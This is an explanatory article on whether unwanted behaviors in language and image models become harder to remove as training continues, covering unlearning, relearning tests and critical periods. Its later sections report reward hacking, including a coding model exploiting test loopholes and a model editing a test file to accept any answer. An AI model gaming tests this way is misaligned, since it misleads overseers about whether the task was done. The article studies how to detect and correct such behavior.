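# Do unwanted behaviors become harder to remove the longer training continues?

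## What makes a behavior hard to remove, and how that is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to a target, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. Developers choose the data and the target, but they do not choose every habit the network forms. A language model can pick up a tendency to flatter, working knowledge of dangerous pathogens, or an odd reaction to one rare phrase, and its developers may notice only after a great deal of further training. They can then try to train the unwanted behavior away. Experiments on image classifiers and language models have given conflicting answers about whether the delay makes this harder. The conflict is partly real and partly a result of using "longer" to mean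 several different things.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in enormous amounts of text. Midtraining usually continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, but the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Post-training is everything after that, and it shapes how the model answers. It consists chiefly of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its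 own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The term "fine-tuning" by itself means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen data set.

Training stages can differ greatly in size. The largest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 1.9 trillion of midtraining and 330 billion of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning came before the fine-tuning. The team used it to train five specialist copies, merged their weights into one model, and then fine-tuned that model on example answers to close the remaining gaps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the more usual order, which is supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better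 and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The order matters for removal because a correction made in one stage has to last through any later stages.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. The K2-Horizon release contains 380 of them. An experimenter can apply the same correction to a model's checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 100,000 and compare the results, or start two runs from one checkpoint and change only one thing between them. Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that no general procedure restores a model's earlier behavior after changes to its shared weights unless someone kept a copy, so only a checkpoint can restore that behavior exactly. Returning to a checkpoint from before an unwanted behavior appeared also removes the behavior. This loses all the training since that checkpoint, so any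 other correction is worth at most the training it preserves.

### Three questions that share one wording

"Longer training" can mean more repetition of the unwanted behavior. The question is then whether the behavior is harder to remove from a model trained on ten thousand examples of it than from a model trained on one thousand.

If the examples of the behavior stop and training moves on to other things, it is much harder to predict whether the behavior will become easier or harder to remove. Other abilities might come to rely on the weights that produce it, which would make it harder to remove. But networks often lose old skills while they learn new ones (researchers call this catastrophic forgetting), so unrelated training might also weaken the behavior without any deliberate effort to remove it.

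Pretraining itself may also run longer before anyone attempts a correction. A network at three trillion tokens may respond differently to every kind of fine-tuning than the same network at one trillion, including fine-tuning unrelated to the behavior. If so, greater difficulty in correcting the behavior would reflect a change in the whole network and would not be evidence that the behavior had become entrenched.

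An experiment can separate the effects of these factors by varying one and holding the others fixed. An ordinary training run doesn't isolate them, because if a behavior is common in web text, more pretraining means more repetitions of it and more of everything else.

Results about removal do not settle when developers should start a preventive measure, such as filtering the data or mixing in examples of good conduct. A behavior could be just as easy to remove late in training as early, while starting prevention early still gave better durability, meaning that its effect held up better under later training, whether harmless or aimed at bringing the behavior back.

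### Removal cost

Some studies count corrective steps and others count tokens. Many do neither, and report how much of the behavior is left after a correction of fixed size. To put them on one scale, let $C(t)$ be the removal cost of a behavior that a model has learned by step $t$:

$$C(t)=\min\{\,n : b(t,n)<e \ \text{ and } \ L(t,n)-L(t,0)\le d\,\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of corrective steps (or tokens), $b(t,n)$ is how often the behavior appears after $n$ steps of correction from checkpoint $t$, and $L(t,n)$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, on the abilities the model should keep. $C(t)$ is the least correction that brings the behavior below rate $e$ while those abilities worsen by no more than $d$. The minimum is taken over every version of the correction the experimenter is willing to try, and $C(t)$ is infinite if none of them works. None of the studies uses this notation,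 which serves here only to compare them.

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) gives the closest published definition, which requires the edited model to do badly on the unwanted behavior and no worse on any behavior completely distinct from it. Their results with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, show why both need to be measured. When they trained the model to fail at predicting toxic text, the average toxicity score of its output after toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.015. But the score fell because the model was no longer producing language. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 4.26 to 15.29, worse than the roughly 10.8 it would get by picking tokens at random.

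A second method penalized toxic text while protecting performance on ordinary text. Its results were nearly perfect on those two measures, with toxicity at 0.009 and loss on ordinary text at 4.24, but loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage rose from 4.62 to 7.40. Whether the correction stays within $d$ therefore depends on which retained abilities are tested.

The choice of $d$ can also decide whether a behavior appears harder to remove after more training. In an invented example, a model has learned to praise a fictional airline in 60 percent of its answers about travel, at both step 10,000 and step 50,000, and an experimenter sets $e$ at 2 percent. The same correction brings both checkpoints to 1.8 percent in 400 steps, but it raises loss on retained abilities by 0.01 in the early checkpoint and by 0.06 in the late one. With $d = 0.1$, both corrections pass and $C$ is 400 for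 each. With $d = 0.02$, the late one fails, and the experimenter has to find a gentler correction. If smaller adjustments, with ordinary text mixed in, reach the target in 1,500 steps with a rise of 0.02, then $C$ for the late checkpoint is 1,500, nearly four times the 400 for the early one.

Few experiments measure $C(t)$ directly. Unlearning research tries to delete particular knowledge or abilities from finished models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that unlearning methods generally run for a fixed budget, after which someone picks the best saved checkpoint. Such a run shows only whether the amount of unlearning needed is above or below the budget. The paper's own method measures that amount, because it stops once the model no longer strongly prefers the text it should forget.

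### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

A behavior is suppressed rather than removed if it no longer shows in a model's outputs but is still in its weights. Suppression is good enough for many purposes, but it is a weaker result. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) complain that papers use "machine unlearning" for refusals, edited facts and lowered output probabilities. They would reserve the term for models that are approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. Retraining a large model to check this is usually too expensive, so researchers use indirect tests.

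The most common measure is the relearning test, in which the experimenter fine-tunes the corrected model and measures how quickly the behavior or knowledge returns. If it was only hidden, the model should need just a little training to recover it, rather than having to learn it from scratch. In a small controlled test, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret the model had apparently forgotten returned within one to three training steps on the secret itself, whichever part of the network the edit had targeted.

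Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to using relearning speed as a test of whether knowledge was removed, because it has no reliable baseline and because training on the forgotten facts may teach them again. They instead applied unlearning to a full set of facts, retrained the model on 628 questions about some of them, and tested it on 157 others whose answers can't be worked out from the first group (the years of unrelated historical events, for example). They considered only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining, which shows that unlearning had left most of the knowledge in place.

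Deeb and Roger also taught the model a set of made-up birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods held up far better in this case, with recovery below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such data set, so the result is only suggestive. But many experiments on removal insert the unwanted behavior by fine-tuning, and those may make removal look easier than it would be for a behavior learned in pretraining.

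The relearning test can understate or overstate how thoroughly a behavior was removed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, took a model released before a benchmark about fictional authors existed and fine-tuned it on questions about some of them. Its accuracy on questions about the rest rose, though it could not have known anything about them. Some apparent recovery therefore comes from learning patterns in the benchmark. A good control is a set of items that the model has seen equally often but never learned. With such a control, *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) still found that previously learned associations came back faster in every run. The test can overstate removal when the correction has wrecked the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes checkpoints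 that recovered little under relearning because their general behavior had already collapsed.

### Capabilities and propensities

What counts as removing a behavior depends on whether the target is a capability or a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as something a model can do and a propensity as something it tends to do. A propensity can easily keep a model from using a capability well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is perfectly able to assign staff to tasks optimally but does it badly because of a bias about age or gender.

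Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is a capability, and suppressing it does little good if anyone with the weights can restore it in an afternoon. Flattery is a propensity. The aim is for the model to flatter users rarely, and for that rate to stay low, while keeping the ability to write a flattering speech for a character in a play. In a relearning test, a few hundred examples might turn almost any competent model into a flatterer, even one that never had the habit. Comparison with a model that was never trained on the behavior or fact being tested is therefore even more important for propensities than for facts.

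### Entanglement

The usual suggestion is that later training makes a behavior harder to remove by increasing its entanglement, the degree to which it shares weights or internal features with abilities that should stay. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network that responds to something in the input. For example, one feature might become active when the person writing seems to want reassurance, and the model might use it both to flatter and to write letters of condolence. A correction that weakens the feature would then reduce the flattery but make the letters worse. If only flattery used the feature, the same correction would reduce the flattery without harming the letters.

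In terms of $C(t)$, entanglement makes it harder to stay within $d$. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves a version of this for single training steps. Past a certain threshold of difficulty, no step can meet the forgetting target without hurting what should remain. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that the harm tends to fall on examples that resemble the forgotten ones. Entanglement seems to be a cause of the damage, since Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, found roughly four times less damage, under two of three methods, in small models built to separate the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be kept. These results don't show how entanglement changes over time. More training could tie further abilities to the shared feature, or could separate flattery and condolence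 into different features.

### What a fair test holds fixed

Five things besides time can make a late checkpoint look harder (or easier) to correct than an early one.

A later checkpoint has normally been trained on more examples of the behavior, which could itself make the behavior harder to remove. A test of timing alone therefore has to give every model the same number of examples and vary only when they appear in training.

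The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, matters both during the correction and before it. During the correction, it affects how much the model's other abilities are damaged. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each and found that, at the same fine-tuning loss, higher rates left the models worse at general tasks. Before the correction, developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, so a final checkpoint differs from a middle one in its recent learning rate as well as in its age. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the rate constant while pretraining a model of eight billion weights. Compared with the best model trained with a falling rate, it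 scored 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning and 1.1 points higher afterward. Comparing checkpoints from runs with a constant rate, like those of the five larger *K2-Horizon* models during pretraining, mostly avoids confusing the effect of age with that of the learning rate.

A third factor is model size, and results at one size are a weak guide to results at another. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models in one family memorized more during fine-tuning, but after unlearning they forgot roughly as well as the small ones and kept more of their other abilities. In models that handle both images and text, *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that size changed the balance between forgetting and damage to the model, but in no consistent direction.

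The measured difficulty of removal also depends on how common the behavior is at the start, since a behavior that appears in 90 percent of answers has further to fall than one that appears in 30 percent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles the equivalent problem in relearning by saving the model after every pass through the data and comparing only checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material. But if longer training makes a behavior more common, and that makes it harder to remove, then matching checkpoints hides part of the effect that the experiment was meant to find. It is safer to report the comparison both with and without matching.

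Finally, the result can depend on how long the correction runs. An early and a late checkpoint can differ widely after 100 corrective steps and be indistinguishable after 1,000, which means the late one was slower to correct but no more resistant in the end. An experiment that stops at 100 steps cannot show whether the difference lasts, and one that measures only at 1,000 will miss the difference.

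## Image classifiers that saw blurred pictures early in training

A critical period is a stretch of early life in which a temporary problem with the senses can do permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered during this period can permanently lose much of the sight in that eye, while covering the eye later does little damage. Biologists usually explain this by chemical changes that make the brain harder to rewire with age. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) brought the idea into deep learning by finding a similar period in image classifiers, which have no such chemistry.

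### The blur experiment

Achille and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank every photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. Each network saw only blurred images for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data). It then trained on sharp images for 160 more epochs, however long the blur had lasted.

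If the images stayed blurred past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp images, and its error rate was up to three times as high. Normal training produces some first-layer filters that respond to fine detail. A network that saw blurred images for too long had only smooth filters in that layer, and it failed to develop the others once the images were sharp.

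In this design, a longer blur also delays the clean training. A second version kept the blur 40 epochs long and changed only when it began. Blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and had little or no effect when introduced late.

Other kinds of bad data did much less harm than blur. Networks first trained on upside-down images or shuffled class labels (every cat labeled a truck, for instance) recovered quickly once the data were corrected. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail.

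The shuffled-label test is the most similar of these to removing an unwanted behavior. The network had learned to give wrong answers, and ordinary training with correct labels fixed this with no lasting loss of accuracy. The features it had learned for telling cats from trucks were still useful, so only the last step, which maps features to labels, had to change.

### Fisher information and the loss of plasticity

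To explain the window, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. A classifier with weights $w$ gives each possible label $y$ a probability $p_w(y|x)$ for an image $x$. A small change $\delta w$ in the weights shifts these probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to $\delta w^{T}F\,\delta w$, where

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s\,s^{T}\big]$$

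is the Fisher information matrix. Here $s=\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)$ is a gradient, which lists how sensitive the log-probability of a label is to each weight. The average runs over training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Where a weight has high Fisher information, a small change to it alters the output a great deal. Where the value is low, one could delete the weight and hardly notice. The full matrix is too large to compute, so Achille and colleagues tracked the sum of its diagonal, which gives one number for the whole network or for a single layer.

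This number rose steeply in the first epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorization and the fall as the removal of redundant connections. The network's sensitivity to a 40-epoch blur followed nearly the same curve and peaked at the same epochs.

Achille and colleagues based their case for lost flexibility on measurements of separate layers. In a network trained normally, the middle layers held most of the information. With blurred images, it moved to the top layers, which deal with the overall shape of the picture. If the blur ended early, information moved back to the middle layers. If the blur ended after the fall in Fisher information, each layer's share barely changed, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped. The researchers called the capacity for such shifts "Information Plasticity"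 and concluded that the network had lost it. They also explained this geometrically, since Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss. In their account, early training takes the network through a narrow, sharply curved passage into a broad valley, where it is trapped if the data change later.

Later work makes this mechanism harder to accept as it stands. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, studied weight decay, a penalty on large weights that helps a network do well on new images. Delaying the penalty by 50 epochs raised the error rate from 5 to 7 percent, about as bad as never using it. But networks with a higher peak of Fisher information ended up more accurate (a correlation of 0.92), whereas in the blur experiment the damaged networks had more Fisher information. When Golatkar and colleagues switched the penalty on or off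 late in training, the weights still changed, but the changes did not improve accuracy.

A fall in total Fisher information is therefore weak evidence that a network can no longer learn. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed small networks for which two popular measures of plasticity are favorable even though training on a particular new task makes no progress. Both measures ignore the new task's labels, as does Fisher information, which the paper did not test. Training the network on the new task and measuring how far the loss falls is a more direct check.

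### The same effect in a network simple enough for equations

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies deep linear networks, which lack almost everything that makes a neural network complicated. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, $y=W_D\cdots W_2W_1x$. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so adding layers changes how the network learns without letting it compute anything new.

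The task was to fill in a table of 100 by 100 numbers from 2,000 known entries. This is possible when a few underlying patterns generate the whole table (the number of patterns is called its rank). If $\sigma_r$ is the strength of pattern $r$ in the network's current guess, then training from small initial weights changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=-D\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/D}\,g_r$$

where $D$ is the number of layers and $g_r$ is how fast the loss would rise if the pattern became stronger. With one layer, the power of $\sigma_r$ is zero, so a pattern's present strength makes no difference. With two layers, the rate is proportional to the strength, and with three it grows faster still. Strong patterns in a deep network therefore change quickly, while weak ones hardly move. A deep network that starts near zero tends to build up a few patterns and leave the rest at nothing, which is usually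 the right way to fill in such a table.

Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a table with ten patterns, then switched to a table with five and trained for another 30,000 epochs. A three-layer network still found a good solution if the switch came before it had learned many of the ten patterns. After a late switch, it kept too many patterns. It could use them to fit the 2,000 entries it was shown, but it filled in the others badly. The harm grew with depth, and a one-layer network showed none because it never learns anything about the missing entries.

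The structure of the data mattered as much as depth. When the networks were trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries, the effect of the first task disappeared. Starting with a simpler table than the final one also did no harm. So early training had a lasting effect only where the later data allowed more than one answer.

A second model in the same paper had two parallel pathways from input to output. Blocking one pathway at the start of training let the other learn every feature. When the block ended, the output was already correct, so no error remained to train the blocked pathway. The imbalance was permanent even though the blocked pathway could still learn.

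### How permanent the damage was

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the drop in accuracy with another standard classifier, then almost closed the gap by raising the learning rate back to its initial value when the sharp images arrived. Achille and colleagues' claim that no amount of additional training could overcome the deficit was therefore too strong.

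The learning rate schedule is probably the reason. In the original experiment, the learning rate shrank by 3 percent every epoch. After 100 epochs of blur, training on clean images began at about 5 percent of the initial rate, so the networks exposed to blur the longest also took the smallest steps when correcting for it. The schedule may also make late blur look less harmful than it would at a higher rate, because the network takes only small steps in response to it. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was a fiftieth of their usual starting value. The decay therefore isn't the whole explanation, but larger steps might still have repaired the damage.

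Pawlak's remedy, resetting the learning rate, worked less well when the bad images affected only some of the classes. The network tended to mistake clean classes for the affected ones, but its overall accuracy stayed high, which made the fault easy to miss. A higher learning rate also disturbs more of what the network has already learned. Unwanted behaviors in language models usually affect only part of what the model does, so raising the learning rate may be a poor way to remove them.

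Some early blur can even help. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, reduced the blur in steps over the first 40 of 200 epochs and kept mixing in some blurred images afterward. Errors on distorted photographs fell by up to 8.3 percent, but accuracy on ordinary ones dropped slightly. They call the critical-period hypothesis "incomplete", though their schedule ends the all-blurred phase at about the point where blur began to harm the 2017 networks.

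### Locating the end of the period

The 2017 method needs many complete training runs to find the window. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, looked for a signal that would show its end during a single run. They treat all the weights as one long vector and track how far it has turned from its random starting direction:

$$1-\frac{\theta^{0}\cdot\theta^{i}}{\lVert\theta^{0}\rVert\,\lVert\theta^{i}\rVert}$$

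where $\theta^0$ is the vector at the start and $\theta^i$ the vector at epoch $i$. This distance climbs quickly and then more slowly. They scale both axes of the graph, fit a straight line to each stretch of five epochs, and declare the period over when the line's angle drops below 45 degrees.

For one classifier on CIFAR-10, this happened at epoch 24. To check this, Fukase and colleagues ran the training 200 times, cutting the number of altered copies of the training images from three per image to one at a different epoch each time. Epoch 24 gave about the best balance of accuracy and training time. They had chosen 45 degrees after preliminary experiments, so the exact match is less impressive than it looks. On five other data sets, the same rule saved roughly half to two-thirds of the training time. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on three of them, rose by about one point on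 another and fell by 2.4 points on the last.

Fukase and colleagues use "critical period" differently, for a period that ends when extra variety in the data no longer justifies the resources it requires. They identified that point without damaging the network. The signal might help a developer decide when to drop a resource-intensive part of training. They did not test whether a bad habit would be harder to correct after epoch 24.

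### Traces of a forgotten language

People adopted abroad as small children often lose their first language completely, yet they relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this in speech recognition models with 109 million weights. They trained one model on German for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, its accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, about what it would get by ignoring the sound and guessing from the preceding text. It eventually did as well in French as a model trained only on French.

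The model kept traces of German after training on French. In the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound, its representations of German recordings still resembled a German-only model's slightly more than a French-only model's did. This resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on French. When Plantinga and colleagues trained the model on German again, it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than a French-only model and 12.8 percent fewer than a model that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from German in particular. Swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than swapping any others.

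This is a modest result for a relearning test, because the model still needed about 86 percent as much training as one learning the language for the first time. In three of four language pairs, the trace was largest after 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and slowly shrank with longer exposure. Plantinga and colleagues did not lower the learning rate late in training, so smaller updates cannot explain why the trace survived.

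Plantinga and colleagues argue that low-level features persist because changing them would disrupt the later layers that depend on them. That would fit the blur experiment, in which blurred images did lasting damage to the network's handling of fine visual detail, while shuffled labels did no lasting harm.

Two earlier studies measured performance rather than internal traces and found no critical period. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained two kinds of small text model on one language and then another. The models learned the second language at least as well as models trained on both from the start, and they forgot most of the first. Extending the training from 6 to 48 epochs per language did not prevent this forgetting. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised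 Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found that speech models trained longer on their first language lost more of their ability to tell its sounds apart, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a critical period only by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered for the first language, which they identified using Fisher information. The penalty preserved that language and hurt the second. They also restarted the learning rate when they switched languages, as is standard in fine-tuning, and they say this may have made the models more flexible. Restarting the learning rate also nearly closed the gap in Pawlak's image classifiers.

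### From missing skills to unwanted behavior

The networks that saw blurred pictures early in training had failed to learn something, whereas a developer who wants to remove flattery from a language model is dealing with a behavior the model has already learned. Lasting difficulty in learning a skill does not imply that existing behaviors are hard to remove. A network that was bad at learning new things might also be bad at learning a correction, or it might lose an old habit just as easily as before.

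The language experiments are more directly relevant to removal. They show that a small model can lose even a whole language when training moves on, and that training much longer on that language doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. The learning rate matters here too.

An unwanted behavior learned early in pretraining might become a foundation for later abilities, as edge detectors are for recognizing cats, but this is conjecture. Flattery or a false belief might be more like the shuffled labels, a late and replaceable use of features that the model needs anyway. None of these experiments put such a behavior into a language model and then tried to train it out.

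In the linear networks, early training stopped mattering once the later data determined the answer. A correction that directly penalizes flattery determines the model's answers to prompts like those in the corrective data, but it may not determine its answers to very different prompts. The linear networks suggest that earlier training could still decide those answers.

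## A video model penalized before and after it learned a shortcut

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested removal more directly than the blur experiments did, by penalizing an unwanted behavior before, during and after a model learned it. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has about eight billion weights and answers questions about videos. As reinforcement learning (RL) continued, its answers depended less on the order of events in the video.

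### The shortcut and the penalty

A question might ask what a child does after dropping a toy. A model can often guess the answer from a single frame, or from what children usually do, and an ordinary reward for correct answers pays just as much for a good guess. Xu therefore added a penalty:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $f$ is 1 if it is in the required format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The
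strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, a correct answer in the right format earns 1 if it changes when the frames are shuffled and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the model earns slightly more for a wrong answer than for a correct one that doesn't depend on frame order.

Xu measured the shortcut with 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, all from outside the training data. The score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. A model that guessed at random among the five options after the shuffle would score about 0.2, and one whose answers never changed would score 1.

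Without a penalty, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, rose sharply until about step 24, and leveled off near 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. The starting score was already high, so RL strengthened an existing tendency more than it created a new one. (Some of the questions may also be answerable from one frame.)

With the penalty in place from the first step, the score leveled off at 0.67 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.48 for $\lambda=2$. Accuracy fell from 0.82 without a penalty to 0.61 and 0.55. Xu interprets this drop as the loss of accuracy that the shortcut had inflated. But at $\lambda=1$, the share of questions the model answered correctly regardless of frame order fell from 0.78 to 0.47, while the share of correct answers that depended on the order rose only from 0.04 to 0.14. On net, about two-thirds of the lost shortcut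 answers became wrong answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a developer wanted to keep the correct guesses.

### The same penalty at three times

For the timing test, Xu took three checkpoints from the unpenalized run and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda=1$.

| Penalty begins | Score at that point | Score under the penalty | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 0.75–0.78 | 0.60 at the end | 0.15–0.18 |
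| During onset | between 0.78 and 0.91 | about 0.74–0.78 at the end | 0–0.17 |
| After onset | about 0.91 | 0.78–0.88 throughout | 0.03–0.13 |

Judged by the final level, the early penalty was much better. The unpenalized run settled at 0.91. Fifty steps of penalty left the early model about 0.31 below that, and the late model only 0.03 to 0.13 below. This comparison matters most for a developer deciding when to act.

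The size of the fall in score is a better guide to whether the shortcut had become harder to remove, and the two runs differ less on that measure. The late model started from a higher score, and its fall may have been only 0.02 less than the early model's. The late penalty may even have had a larger proportional effect on the share of answers that changed with the shuffle. That share rose from about 0.24 to 0.40 in the early run, a factor of 1.7, and from 0.09 to between 0.12 and 0.22 in the late run, a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The late penalty was probably less effective, but these numbers don't show that it was much less effective.

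Removing the shortcut could also be slower after onset even if it isn't deeply embedded in the weights. Xu used a common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and training favors the answers that earn more than the group's average. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. After onset, few answers depended on frame order, so training had less good behavior to reinforce. If this is the explanation, removal should start slowly and then speed up.

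### Slow or permanent

Xu describes the result as a "critical intervention window", much like the critical periods in image classifiers. The run penalized with $\lambda=1$ from the first step makes that comparison doubtful. It formed the shortcut anyway, with the score peaking near 0.89. The same penalty applied to a slightly later checkpoint, still before onset, brought the score down to 0.60. If only an early start mattered, the run penalized from the first step should have done at least as well. The difference may be chance, since Xu ran each of these only once.

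That run then reversed most of what it had learned, and its score fell to 0.67 within 150 steps. So the same penalty can undo a well-developed shortcut if it is applied for long enough. The late model had only 50 steps, so it may only have needed more time. But its shortcut had formed without any penalty, so it might not have followed the same course. Extending the late run by a few hundred steps would settle this.

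The experiment covers one model, one kind of penalty and one run at each starting time. Xu's two unpenalized runs agreed closely, but in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the onset of cheating in coding tasks varied substantially between repeated runs of the same setup. The late model had also practiced the shortcut for longer and been rewarded for it by RL, so the test does not separate the age of the habit from the amount of repetition. Because the penalty and the score use the same shuffle, a lower score shows that the model's answers respond to shuffling but is weaker evidence that the model follows events.

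### A coding model corrected after onset

The shortcut in Xu's experiment is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Most research on reward hacking uses programming tasks, where a model can cheat the tests that grade its code. Xu's seems to be the only published experiment that applies the same correction at several checkpoints of an RL run. The closest other experiment, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), applies a correction at only one point, after the reward hacking has begun.

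Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model with 14 billion weights against an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. For example, the model could pass a test by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on these tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones. Hacks made up a quarter of the model's programs by about step 164 and 40 percent by about step 180. At that point, they copied the model and switched the copy's reward to the complete tests. The copy's hacking rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent.

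This correction came after onset and still worked quickly. One likely reason is that the coding model had a good alternative. Its pass rate on the complete tests had peaked at 49 percent around step 100, and honest solutions recovered toward that level after the switch. The video model's answers, by contrast, had rarely depended on frame order even before RL. The coding model was also still climbing toward a ceiling of about 65 percent when the correction began, and a later switch might have taken longer.

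The fix only suppressed the hacking. When Beigi and colleagues restored the loopholes 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A fairer baseline would be a model that had trained just as long on the complete tests and never seen the loopholes, since it would also have become a better programmer.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes changing a model's reward around the time an unwanted habit began. The model was learning to edit videos and received extra reward for intermediate steps. After about 30 updates, this extra reward kept rising while the reward for results fell, because the model went on gathering evidence and often never delivered a finished edit. Fading the extra reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. On three types of task, the model then did about as well as one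 rewarded only for results (0.568 against 0.559), and on another it improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050. This is evidence for acting at or before onset, but the change removed the cause of the habit early, so it doesn't show how hard the habit would have been to remove later.

### Removing the examples before training

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared penalties during RL with a correction made before the model had seen any examples of the behavior. Their task is a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file but can also edit a second file containing the test, so it can cheat by changing the test to accept any answer.

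They fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to cheat from RL alone, and it hardly cheated after this fine-tuning either. But when RL followed the fine-tuning, its cheating rate rose above 80 percent and reached 96 percent in the final evaluation.

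Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning and ran the same RL. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, the best result of any version. With the cheats left in the data, penalties during RL kept cheating below 20 percent and let honest performance keep improving. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also reduced cheating, but they lowered honest performance too, to zero under the stricter wording.

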